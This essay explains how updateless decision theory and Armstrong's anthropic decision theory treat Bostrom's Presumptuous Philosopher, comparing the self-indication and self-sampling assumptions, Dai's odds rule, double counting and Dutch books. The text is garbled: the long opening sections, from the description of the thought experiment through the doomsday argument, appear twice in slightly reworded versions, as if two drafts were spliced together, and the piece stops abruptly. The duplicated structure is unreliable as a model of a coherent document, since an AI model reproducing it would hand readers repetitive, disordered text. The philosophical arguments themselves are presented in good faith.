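# Updateless decision theory and Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher

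## Bostrom's thought experiment and the dispute over credence

The Presumptuous Philosopher is a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. It concerns anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may conclude from their existence as observers. In the story, a philosopher tries to settle a question in physics by counting observers, reasoning that you are more likely to find yourself in a universe that has more of them. Bostrom meant the story as an objection to this kind of argument, but some readers have accepted the conclusion. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out online from 2009, the question is instead how the philosopher should act.

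*The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to the physicist Ken Olum, sets the thought experiment in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, but T1 gives it a trillion trillion observers (10^24) and T2 a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). The theoretical considerations that led to these two candidates, called "super-duper symmetry", favour neither. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one of them out when the presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already "about a trillion times more likely to be true than T1".

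### Two rules for counting observers

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and updating means revising credences in the light of an observation. With only two theories, the easiest way to update is to use odds, the ratio of the credence in T2 to the credence in T1. You multiply the starting odds by the probability of the observation if T2 is true, divided by its probability if T1 is true. The physicists start at 1:1. The philosopher adds only the observation "I exist", with no new measurement, so the updated odds depend on how probable that observation is under each theory.

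Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The picture behind the rule is a lottery. You might never have existed, and a universe with more observers had more places that you could have filled. So SIA multiplies the prior credence in each theory by the number of observers:

T2 : T1 = (1/2 × 10^36) : (1/2 × 10^24) = 10^12 : 1

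This is the philosopher's trillion to one. It leaves T1 with a credence of about one in a trillion.

The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), on which you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. If the class includes every observer, the total number of observers doesn't affect the odds, because only the fraction whose evidence matches yours matters. Suppose that under either theory one observer in a billion has exactly the philosopher's evidence. T1 then contains 10^15 such observers and T2 contains 10^27, so SIA still yields odds of a trillion to one for T2. But the fraction is the same under both theories, so SSA leaves the odds even, and there is still reason to run the experiment.

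*A Stranger Priority?*, Joe Carlsmith's 2022 doctoral thesis at Oxford, gives a case that makes it hard to use neither rule and leave one's own existence out of the matter. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. On tails all ten wear red jackets; on heads one wears red and nine wear blue. You see that your jacket is red. That should make tails the better guess, and both rules give it odds of ten to one: SIA because tails puts ten people in your situation and heads only one, SSA because the whole reference class wears red on tails and only a tenth of it does on heads. Someone who simply splits the original 50 per cent for each outcome among the people in red stays at even odds, and so learns nothing from the jacket.

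### The reductio

Bostrom's argument is a reductio, which refutes a principle by deriving something absurd from it. If SIA is correct, the philosopher is entitled to near-certainty about T2 before anyone has run the test. But nobody can be entitled to that by reasoning alone, so SIA is not correct. Bostrom and Ćirković call the case "something close to a reductio". The hedge is fair, since the premise that reasoning alone can't justify such certainty is an intuition, though a strong one, and SIA's defenders can reject it.

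Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the starting odds were even, but he doubts that they should be. He compares the case to a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You would refuse, even if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust must shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps credence in a cosmological theory should shrink in the same way with the size of the universe it describes. A trillionfold penalty on T2 would then cancel the trillionfold bonus it gets from SIA.

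Against this, Bostrom and Ćirković point out that cosmologists show no distaste for enormous universes, and that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, not little matter or space. They also give a second case that avoids the penalty, because the two theories agree about the size of the universe but one predicts a trillion times the density of observers. The philosopher stakes ten thousand dollars to win one thousand on the crowded theory, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, so the philosopher's odds fall from 10^12 to 10^6. That is still high enough for him to take the same bet again, and Bostrom and Ćirković write that by now he is "making a fool of himself".

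Penalising theories in proportion to their number of observers, instead of their volume, would cancel the effect of SIA in every case and defeat Olum's purpose in adopting it.

### What it costs to reject SIA

The reason was the doomsday argument. Roughly 70 billion humans came before you. Compare a future in which 200 billion humans ever live with one in which 200 trillion do. If you are a random draw from all of them, a birth rank of about 70 billion is a thousand times more probable in the short future than in the long one. Say you began, as in Carlsmith's version, with a 10 per cent credence in the short future, based on what you know about nuclear war, pandemics and so on. SSA takes you above 99 per cent. SIA gives the factor of a thousand back, because the long future holds a thousand times as many people, and you return to 10 per cent. (Bostrom's philosopher gets no such cancellation,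 since nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos.)

SSA can also produce a presumptuous philosopher. Carlsmith imagines that Earth lies at the centre of a spherical universe, that we know this, and that everyone elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. With Bostrom's numbers, equally many observers share our evidence under T1 and T2, so SIA leaves the odds even. But our share of the reference class is a trillion times smaller if T2 is true, so SSA favours T1 by a trillion to one, and a believer in SSA would tell the physicists not to bother with an experiment. This seems to me the strongest objection to using the case to choose between the rules, because a small change in what the observers know about their location makes SSA give the presumptuous answer instead of SIA.

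## Bostrom's thought experiment and the dispute over credence

The Presumptuous Philosopher, from Nick Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, is a thought experiment in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may conclude from the fact that they exist as observers. A philosopher tries to settle a question in physics by counting observers, reasoning that you are more likely to find yourself in a universe with more of them. Bostrom meant the story as an objection to this kind of argument, but some readers have accepted the philosopher's conclusion. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out online from 2009, instead addresses how the philosopher should act.

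*The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to the physicist Ken Olum, sets the thought experiment in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, but T1 gives it a trillion trillion observers (10^24) and T2 a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). The theoretical considerations that narrowed the field, called "super-duper symmetry", favour neither theory. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. The philosopher tells them not to bother, saying that T2 is already "about a trillion times more likely to be true than T1".

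### Two rules for counting observers

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and updating means revising credences in light of an observation. With only two theories, it is easiest to work in odds, here the ratio of the credence in T2 to the credence in T1. To update, you multiply the starting odds by the probability of the observation if T2 is true, divided by its probability if T1 is true. The physicists start at 1:1. The philosopher has no new measurement, only the observation "I exist", so the updated odds depend on how probable that observation is under each theory.

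Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The picture behind the rule is a lottery. You might never have existed, and a universe with more observers had more places that you could have filled. So SIA multiplies the prior credence in each theory by the number of observers:

T2 : T1 = (1/2 × 10^36) : (1/2 × 10^24) = 10^12 : 1

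This is the philosopher's trillion to one. It leaves T1 with a credence of about one in a trillion.

The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), on which you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. If the class includes every observer, the odds depend on the fraction whose evidence matches yours, not on the total number. Suppose that under either theory one observer in a billion has the philosopher's evidence. T1 then contains 10^15 such observers and T2 contains 10^27, so SIA still favors T2 by a trillion to one. But the fraction is the same under both theories, so SSA leaves the odds even and the experiment goes ahead.

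*A Stranger Priority?*, Joe Carlsmith's 2022 doctoral thesis at Oxford, describes a case that makes it hard to reject both rules and ignore one's own existence. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. On tails all ten wear red jackets; on heads one wears red and nine wear blue. You wake up and see that your jacket is red. Tails now seems clearly the better guess, and both rules favour it by ten to one. SIA does so because tails puts ten people in your situation and heads only one, and SSA because everyone in the reference class wears red on tails but only a tenth do on heads. Someone who uses neither rule, and simply splits the original 50 per cent for each outcome among the people in red, stays at even odds even after seeing the jacket.

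### The reductio

Bostrom's argument is a reductio, which refutes a principle by deriving something absurd from it. If SIA is correct, the philosopher is entitled to be nearly certain that T2 is true before anyone has run the test. But armchair reasoning alone can't entitle anyone to that certainty, so SIA is not correct. Bostrom and Ćirković call the case "something close to a reductio", and the hedge is fair, since the premise about armchair reasoning is a strong intuition that SIA's defenders can reject.

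Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the starting odds were even, but he doubts that they should be. His analogy is a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You would refuse even if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust must shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps credence in a cosmological theory should shrink in the same way with the size of the universe it describes. A trillionfold penalty on T2 would then cancel SIA's trillionfold bonus.

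Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no distaste for enormous universes, and that simplicity in science usually means having few independent assumptions, not little matter or space. They also describe a second case that avoids the penalty, in which the two theories agree about the size of the universe but one predicts a trillion times as many observers in it. The philosopher stakes $10,000 to win $1,000 on that theory, and loses when an experiment favors the other one. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, the philosopher's odds fall from 10^12 to 10^6, which is still high enough to take the same bet again. Bostrom and Ćirković write that the philosopher is by now "making a fool of himself".

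One could penalise theories for their number of observers instead of their volume. But a penalty proportional to that number would cancel the effect of SIA in every case, including the Doomsday argument, which Olum used SIA to rebut.

### What it costs to reject SIA

The reason was the doomsday argument. Your birth rank, meaning your place in the sequence of all humans, is roughly 70 billion. Compare a future in which 200 billion humans ever live with one in which 200 trillion do. If you are a random draw from all of them, a rank of 70 billion is a thousand times more probable in the short future than in the long one. Say you began, as in Carlsmith's version, with a 10 per cent credence in the short future, based on what you know about nuclear war, pandemics and so on. SSA takes you above 99 per cent. SIA gives the factor of a thousand back, because the long future holds a thousand times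 as many people, and you return to 10 per cent. (Bostrom's philosopher gets no such cancellation, since nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos.)

SSA can also produce a presumptuous philosopher. Carlsmith imagines that Earth lies at the centre of a spherical universe, that we know this, and that everyone elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. With Bostrom's numbers, T1 and T2 then contain equally many observers who share our evidence, so SIA leaves the odds even. Under SSA, our share of the reference class is a trillion times smaller if T2 is true, so the odds become a trillion to one in favour of T1, and the believer in SSA tells the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary. This considerably weakens Bostrom's case as a way of choosing between the rules, because a change in what observers know about their location is enough to make SSA presumptuous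 instead of SIA.

SSA also doesn't specify who belongs in the reference class. Suppose heads produces one human and nine chimpanzees, tails produces ten humans, and you wake up human. Your credence in heads should be 1/11 if chimpanzees count and 1/2 if they don't.

Bostrom also objects to SSA with an all-inclusive reference class. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he imagines Adam and Eve as the only people so far, certain that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam can then expect the deer, because if it failed to come he would be one of the first two people out of billions, which SSA makes extremely improbable. Bostrom argues that Adam has no real power over deer, only a rational expectation that would almost certainly turn out false. He still finds the remaining result repugnant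 enough to move to a more general theory, in which the reference class can vary with what the observer knows at the time. Carlsmith objects that this looks like redrawing the class until the answers come out right. A class so narrow that it contains only people with your exact evidence would also block the inference from the red jacket, which is the kind of inference Bostrom wants to keep.

### Accepting the conclusion

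Given the problems with the alternatives, Carlsmith calls the philosopher's conclusion "a bullet we should consider biting". He does not endorse it, and he grants that it is a bad result.

Carlsmith's main argument is that the philosopher only applies on a large scale the reasoning that many people accept on a small one. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin decides whether Beauty wakes once (on Monday, if heads) or twice (on Monday and Tuesday, if tails), and on Tuesday she has no memory of Monday. Carlsmith uses an argument from the philosopher Cian Dorr that, on waking, her credence in heads should be one third. In a modified version of the problem, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, so she should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of one quarter. An hour after she wakes, a bell rings only if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If she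 hears no bell, she can rule out that combination, which leaves three equally likely ones, only one of them with heads. It seems not to matter whether Beauty hears a bell on Tuesday after heads or sleeps through the day, so her credence in the original problem should also be one third.

But if tails produces a trillion wakings instead of two, the same reasoning gives odds of a trillion to one for tails. This is the philosopher's answer with a coin in place of the physics. Anyone who accepts one third in Sleeping Beauty but rejects the philosopher's answer has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. One candidate is that a coin has an objective chance, while the even odds on T1 and T2 come from loosely accumulated theoretical evidence. Carlsmith doesn't see why that should matter, and it is hard to see how it would, since SIA treats a prior credence the same way wherever it came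 from. The critic does better to reject one third at the start and defend one half in Sleeping Beauty. That position is consistent, but someone who reaches it through SSA also has to accept SSA's problems.

Carlsmith also thinks the story of the lost bets is a little unfair. If SIA is correct, the philosopher almost certainly wins, so a story in which the philosopher keeps losing is like one in which someone bets that Bob won't win the lottery and Bob wins twice in a row. This seems right, but the discomfort about armchair certainty doesn't depend on the bets. Carlsmith's reminder that nobody should be certain of SIA is more useful. A person who gives SIA 90 per cent and SSA 10 per cent, and averages their verdicts weighted by those credences, still has a 5 per cent credence in T1, which makes a cheap experiment well worth running.

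Infinity is a harder problem for Carlsmith. Under SIA, if you give any credence above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you become certain that the universe is infinite. SIA then can't choose among the infinite universes, because it has to compare one infinite number with another. Bostrom stipulated that T1 and T2 are finite, so his case avoids this problem, but the problem is still a reason not to rely heavily on SIA. SSA also has trouble with infinite populations, which helps Carlsmith's case only a little.

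A different defence of the philosopher appeals to the history of science. In the comments under a 2009 post by Dai about the case, one reader argued that the philosopher makes a poor target for critics of SIA, because the known universe has kept getting bigger. Someone at the dawn of time who predicted this, the reader said, would have been right repeatedly without backing any particular theory. Another reader replied that the Steady State theory had implied a larger universe than the Big Bang did, and had lost out to it. The Steady State theory had wide support in the 1950s and early 1960s, according to *Philosophy of Religion 13* (2008), a post on the blog Logic Matters. It described a universe that looks the same at every time as well as in every direction. In this universe, new matter appears continuously, at about one hydrogen atom per century in the volume of a skyscraper, which keeps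 the density constant as the galaxies recede.

The reply was that the philosopher need only expect the universe to turn out big in the end, not the bigger theory to be right every time, and that multiverse theories have since raised estimates of its size again. That may be true, but Bostrom's philosopher claims odds of a trillion to one between two specific theories, and a general tendency towards bigness doesn't support odds that extreme. People who first see a small part of something will also mostly revise their estimates of its size upwards, whatever they think about anthropics, which would also explain the historical record.

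All of these writers ask what credence a reasonable person in the philosopher's position should have in T2. Bostrom allows some freedom in choosing a reference class, though not enough to excuse the philosopher, and Carlsmith deliberately separates what to believe from how to bet. Both sides assume that a correct credence exists, whether it is even odds or a trillion to one, and that the philosopher can look for it before deciding what to do.

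## How an updateless agent works out the bet

In updateless decision theory, the philosopher can choose a bet without first settling that credence. Suppose that everyone in the philosopher's position, in whichever universe is real, reasons the same way. The philosopher then asks which way of betting would be best for all of them, given the even odds the physicists initially assigned to T1 and T2.

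### Choosing a policy

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats an agent as a decision algorithm, S, which takes everything the agent remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The world is a program that runs S wherever someone who reasons this way faces a choice. Two people who run S on the same input make the same decision, so anyone working out what S should return has to count the results everywhere it runs.

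The agent doesn't know which program describes the real world, so it gives each candidate a weight. What the weights mean is disputed, but here they can stand for the physicists' prior probabilities. New observations don't change these weights. The agent looks for the best policy, a rule that specifies what it does for each thing it might observe. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) reduces the theory to choosing the policy with the highest unconditional expected utility. This is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its original weight.

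In Dai's first version, S works out an output only for the input it has received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a revised version in which S scores every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, keeps the best one, and then looks up the output for the input it receives. The revision matters when people who see different things have to coordinate. Both versions lead to the same bets in Bostrom's case.

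You can sometimes do better by ignoring what you know when you choose, though this may seem perverse. One of AlephNeil's examples is Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can read your mind will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. Death is worth 0 to you, rescue is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once in town, you have 10 if you keep your money and 9 if you pay, so if you decide based on where you are, you keep it. But the driver foresees this and leaves you in the desert with 0, whereas someone with a policy of paying ends up with 9. Bostrom's case has no mind reader, but the policy still matters because a very large number of people make the same decision, and far more of them do so if T2 is true.

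### The odds rule

Dai's 2009 post *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* applies the theory to Bostrom's case. A physical theory needs initial conditions before it describes a particular universe, so T1 and T2 each cover many world programs. The weights on the T1 programs add up to one half, as do those on the T2 programs. S runs about a trillion times more often in the T2 programs, which affects the results of a decision but not the weights.

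Suppose a machine offers every observer a bet that pays y dollars if T2 is true and costs x dollars if T1 is true. (It has to be a machine that creates and destroys the money, because, as Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes, an altruist would also care about a human bookmaker's losses.) The agent then works through five steps:

1. Weight the worlds. Here w1 = w2 = 1/2.
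2. List the policies. Nothing yet distinguishes one bettor's situation from another's, so either everyone accepts or everyone declines.
3. Count the people who follow the policy in each world. If every observer bets, n1 = 10^24 and n2 = 10^36.
4. Value the results. Let a1 and a2 be the value that the agent puts on each dollar won or lost by each bettor under T1 and T2.
5. Choose the better policy. Accepting gains w2 × n2 × a2 × y if T2 is true and loses w1 × n1 × a1 × x if T1 is true, while declining changes nothing.

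The agent should therefore accept whenever the gain is larger than the loss, which gives the longest odds at which it will back T2:

acceptable odds on T2 = (w2 × n2 × a2) : (w1 × n1 × a1)

At odds of 5:1, for example, the agent will risk up to five dollars to win one.

Dai later gave a simpler version in which everyone is born as an adult who follows UDT and immediately gets the chance to win $1 if T2 is true and lose $1 if T1 is true. Dai describes this bet as a transfer of wealth from people in T1 worlds to people in T2 worlds. A total utilitarian, who values the sum of everyone's welfare, counts each dollar equally wherever it falls, so a1 = a2 = 1. An average utilitarian, who values welfare per person, divides each dollar by the population, so a1 = 1/10^24 and a2 = 1/10^36. The rule gives:

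Total utilitarian: (1/2 × 10^36 × 1) : (1/2 × 10^24 × 1) = 10^12 : 1

Average utilitarian: (1/2 × 10^36 × 1/10^36) : (1/2 × 10^24 × 1/10^24) = 1 : 1

So the total utilitarian bets exactly as Bostrom's philosopher would, but still puts a weight of one half on T1. The average utilitarian is indifferent to the one-dollar bet, because it moves the average by a dollar in either world. (Selfish bettors are harder to place, since the rule needs to know whose dollars count.)

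The n in the rule is the number of bettors, which can differ from the number of observers. If only one observer in a billion gets the offer, both values of n shrink by the same factor and the odds don't change. But if exactly one philosopher gets the offer in each universe, the total utilitarian's odds are even. Armstrong points out that SIA also gives even odds here, because the philosopher is more likely to exist in the larger universe, but any given observer there is less likely to be the philosopher, and the two effects cancel. The average utilitarian now backs T1 at a trillion to one, because a dollar raises the average more in a smaller population. SSA gave the same odds when Carlsmith put Earth at the centre of a spherical universe.

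One reader of Dai's post compared Bostrom's case to a tired driver who picks one of two motels at random, knowing that one has 10 rooms and the other 100. The driver has no reason to expect to wake up in the larger one. That is correct, but there is only one driver to bet whichever motel he picks, whereas T2 contains a trillion times as many philosophers as T1.

### A dollar against a death

Dai's 2009 post uses higher stakes. The physicists' experiment costs a dollar. If people skip it and assume T2, they will eventually build a power plant on that assumption, and if T1 is true the plant will blow up and kill someone. Let D be the value of that death in dollars. Compared with running the experiment, skipping it is worth $1 to each decider under T2 and 1 − D dollars under T1, where the decider also saves the dollar but causes a death. Skipping is the better policy when:

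Total utilitarian: 10^36 × 1 + 10^24 × (1 − D) > 0, so D < 10^12 + 1

Average utilitarian: 1 + (1 − D) > 0, so D < 2

If a death counts as ten million dollars, the total utilitarian strongly prefers to skip the experiment, since that policy saves a trillion dollars under T2 for every death it causes under T1. The average utilitarian would run the experiment to prevent any loss above two dollars. Dai compares the choice to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Torture vs. Dust Specks, a puzzle about whether dust specks in enough people's eyes could be worse than the torture of one person.

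A commenter observed that anyone who believes SIA and maximises utility must take a 50 per cent risk of killing someone to save a dollar. A believer in SIA would reply that the risk is one in a trillion. A total utilitarian who follows UDT can't make that reply, because they give T1 half the weight. They accept the deaths in T1 for the sake of the savings in the other world.

Another commenter thought the death complicated the problem needlessly and suggested measuring everything in dust specks. Each person chooses between getting one speck if the world is large and getting a hundred if it is small. The total utilitarian chooses the hundred and the average utilitarian chooses the one, so they disagree even when the stakes are trivial, and their disagreement doesn't depend on how anyone values a life.

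### How evidence enters

An agent that never changes its weights can still learn, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai's original post illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball comes out, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent starts with 1/2, then states 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. It reaches the same figures as ordinary updating just by choosing the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

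The same method works for the physics experiment. Suppose the physicists run it after all, it has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, and the result favours T1. To decide what to do on seeing this result, the agent counts only the people who see it. Under T1 that is nearly all 10^24 of them. Under T2 it is 10^36 × 10^−6, or 10^30 on average. The odds are now:

Total utilitarian: 10^30 : 10^24 = 10^6 : 1 on T2

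Average utilitarian: 10^−6 : 1, or a million to one on T1

The total utilitarian ends up in the same position as Bostrom's philosopher after he lost the first bet. The table below compares whole policies by their expected winnings when everyone bets one dollar at even money after the result comes in.

| Policy | Total utilitarian (sum over everyone) | Average utilitarian (per person) |
|---|---|---|
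| Always bet on T2 | About $5 × 10^35 | $0 |
| Always bet on T1 | About −$5 × 10^35 | $0 |
| Bet on whichever theory the result favours | About $10^30 less than always betting on T2 | Just under $1 |

Following the experiment is almost as good for the total utilitarian as always betting on T2. It is slightly worse because a misleading result under T2, though rare, would make so many people lose. The average utilitarian has no such reason to distrust the result and follows it.

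An observation can change the bet only if a larger share of bettors make it in one world than in the other. In Dai's one-dollar version, the bettors get the same offer again after they have looked around for a while. If they have seen nothing that bears on T1 and T2, they have no reason to demand new odds, because everyone else would change their odds too, and they might as well have started with the new ones. The observation "I exist" doesn't change the bet either, since every bettor makes it in both worlds.

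### Counting the same people twice

The number of observers can enter the calculation through the philosopher's credence or through the number of linked bets, but an agent who uses both counts it twice. Suppose a total utilitarian first updates by SIA, which gives odds of 10^12 to one for T2, and then reasons that a trillion times as many people will win if T2 is true as will lose if T1 is true. The utilitarian will then accept odds of 10^12 × 10^12, or 10^24 to one.

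This is a terrible policy by the original weights, which are equal for the two theories. The philosopher would now risk 10^18 dollars to win one. If everyone does so, together they win 10^36 dollars under T2 and lose 10^42 under T1.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses an example with smaller numbers from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You start at even odds on a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time tells you it is true. The sensible odds are now 99 to one. But if the universe holds many copies of you with calculators, 99 times as many see "true" when the statement is true as when it is false. Someone who updates on the calculator and then also counts the copies' winnings will bet at odds of 9,801 to one (99 × 99).

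Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, describes a case in which the update is beyond dispute. A million people sit in separate rooms, and someone tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. On heads everyone has to name a side of the coin, and on tails only one person, picked at random, has to do so. Humanity survives only if every answer matches the coin. A policy of answering "tails" therefore saves humanity 999 times in a thousand, while a policy of answering "heads" saves it only once. But if you are asked, heads becomes about a thousand times more likely than tails, because on tails you had only a one in a million chance of being picked. Since everyone else reasons as you do, answering "heads" then seems almost certain to save humanity.

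Each of the million people mistakenly takes full credit for an outcome that they produce together. One reader replied that someone who updates should claim only part of the responsibility for a joint decision. This repairs the calculation, because if each person takes a millionth of the credit on heads and all of it on tails, the odds return to 999 to one for tails.

The choice of how to count linked decisions corresponds to a familiar division in decision theory. In causal decision theory you consider only what your own act brings about, so you ignore the other bettors. In evidential decision theory (EDT) you consider what you should expect given that you act in a certain way, which includes the matching acts of people who reason as you do. Armstrong observes that someone who combines SSA with evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as someone who combines SIA with causal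 decision theory. For a total utilitarian with Bostrom's numbers, the four combinations give these odds on T2:

| Rule for credence | Counting only one's own bet | Counting all linked bets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 : 1 | 10^12 : 1 |
| SIA | 10^12 : 1 | 10^24 : 1 |

A person who bets at a trillion to one might therefore be nearly certain of T2, or might think T1 and T2 equally likely and be taking everyone else who is betting into account. Armstrong concludes that you can't infer someone's anthropic beliefs from their behaviour.

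However, whether SSA and SIA match depends on the reference class. In Carlsmith's spherical universe, SIA gives even odds when one counts only one's own bet. SSA with an all-inclusive reference class favours T1 even when one counts all the linked bets, because both worlds contain the same number of them. SSA and SIA match again if the reference class contains only the people who face the bet.

### Does double counting discredit SIA?

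Some critics treat these bad bets as evidence against SIA itself. Their best example is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni takes one for Sleeping Beauty from the philosopher R. Briggs, and it is easy to follow in whole dollars. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she gives heads a credence of one third, and counts both wakings on tails because her two decisions are linked, she values the second bet at:

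1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × (2 × 6) = +$1.67

Beauty takes both bets and loses $2 however the coin lands. At the even odds she gave the coin on Sunday, the second bet had an expected value of −$3.50, so an updateless Beauty would have turned it down.

DiGiovanni replies that Beauty can avoid the loss if she can commit on Sunday. She has nothing to update on then, so she can see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't commit, she wakes up with reason to think that tails is more likely, and she has to act on what she believes then. The combined loss doesn't show that taking the second bet was a mistake at the time.

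DiGiovanni's other main argument is that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on ethics or on decision theory. Double counting is a problem only for people who count linked decisions and also care about the other bettors' winnings. Someone who gave up SIA to avoid it would have to base their estimate of the universe's size partly on how altruistic they were. This is a good reason not to treat the bets as a refutation of SIA. The problem comes from combining SIA with that way of betting, and a bettor can avoid it by betting differently.

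Refusing to update can also lead to bad bets, as DiGiovanni shows with a version of the red jackets. Ten people wear red on tails and only one does on heads, and everyone in red can take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone in red who doesn't update and considers only their own winnings values the bet at 50 cents. But before God hands out the jackets, each person has only a one-in-ten chance of wearing red if the coin lands heads, so a policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × 2 − 1/2 × 1, or −40 cents. The 50-cent valuation ignores the number of people in red, which the double counter included twice.

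DiGiovanni grants that some people will take it as a basic principle that a choice should be best by the original weights, and doesn't claim to prove them wrong. A commenter argued that agents who foresee this kind of problem will bind their later selves not to update, so nearly all agents should eventually be updateless, which would be odd if updating were correct. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike those agents, they had not been bound in advance, so a policy that suited the others gave them no reason to stop updating.

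But unlike Beauty on Sunday, Bostrom's philosopher never had a chance to commit to a policy before having the evidence that SIA uses, because that evidence is the philosopher's own existence. On DiGiovanni's view, then, a total utilitarian who accepts SIA and counts linked bets seems to be right to back T2 at 10^24 to one. Those odds are a trillion times more extreme than the original philosopher's. Judged by the physicists' even odds, the policy is ruinous for the people it is meant to benefit.

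## How Armstrong's theory ties the odds to preferences

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is designed to reach the updateless bet without an earlier commitment. Armstrong calls it "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT, meaning the version for cases where the number of observers or copies is uncertain. As in UDT, the weights on worlds stay fixed, and Armstrong takes them to be the probabilities that someone who exists in none of the worlds would assign. Armstrong also works out in more detail how the bet depends on what the bettor cares about, which is hardest to do for selfish bettors.

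### Three principles

Armstrong derives the bets from three principles, with Sleeping Beauty as the test case. Under one of them, consistency over time, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. It can do this, for example, by putting money in escrow or just resolving to be a consistent person. Beauty can commit on Sunday to her decisions for both Monday and Tuesday, but she can't commit on Monday to a decision for Tuesday because she won't remember it.

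That argument doesn't cover the incubator version of the problem, where nobody exists before the coin toss and the coin decides whether one person or two are created, in identical rooms. Here Armstrong relies on the irrelevance of outside details, meaning that if the same agents face the same choices, with the same probabilities and results, how they got there shouldn't matter. Suppose Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her the memories back for just long enough to make her decision. She has no reason to pay, because they contain nothing relevant to the bet. So the people in the rooms should bet as an earlier Beauty would have wanted them to, and by the same reasoning so should Bostrom's philosopher.

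A defender of updating such as DiGiovanni can object that Beauty was certain to wake at least once, but a person in the incubator might never have existed, and believers in SIA count existing as evidence. The two cases have the same probabilities only if you use the outsider's probabilities, and the two sides disagree about whether to use those. The principle is a clear statement of the updateless view, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already hold that view.

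The principle of the irrelevance of inside details applies to selfish agents, who can't bind one another because each wants the money for itself. Under this principle, agents should choose the same way in two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of decisions and the same payoffs to each agent. Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist could object to treating the decisions as linked, but suggests that selfish agents regard the principle as a deal they would all like everyone to keep.

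### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let x be the price. On heads she buys one coupon and loses x. On tails she buys two and makes 1 − x on each. Seen from Sunday, a policy of buying is worth:

Total utilitarian: 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, so she pays up to £2/3

Average utilitarian: 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so she pays up to £1/2

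The average utilitarian counts the two wakings on tails as two people. An agent who cares only about a cause, such as making paperclips, also pays up to £2/3, because both coupons' profits go to the cause. These prices match the credences in tails that SIA and SSA give Beauty when she wakes, although she uses only the coin's 50 per cent chance of tails, which everyone agrees on.

The average utilitarian's price changes if she also cares about people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose there are N of them. On tails the population is N + 2, so the two gains raise the average by 2(1 − x)/(N + 2). On heads it is N + 1, so the loss lowers the average by x/(N + 1). She breaks even when:

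x = 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4)

With no outsiders this is 50p. One outsider raises it to 57p and ten to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders, N, grows. In a large population one extra person hardly changes the denominator, so two gains add almost twice as much to the average as one.

SSA behaves the same way when outsiders join the reference class. The share of the class who are Beauties waking up is then 2/(N + 2) on tails and 1/(N + 1) on heads, and if you update on being one of them, your credence in tails is also 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4). Armstrong compares the reference-class problem to a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism, that your decisions change with the population you care about. An average utilitarian can give a moral reason for including or excluding someone, but a believer in SSA can't give one for the chimpanzees. Even so, it is odd that the price of a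 coupon depends on how many people live in distant galaxies.

### Bettors who are not identical

So far every bettor has been an exact copy of the others. To cover agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, their decisions make it true. For example, two identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so. If they believe they will decide differently, they will still decide alike, so this second linking is not self-confirming.

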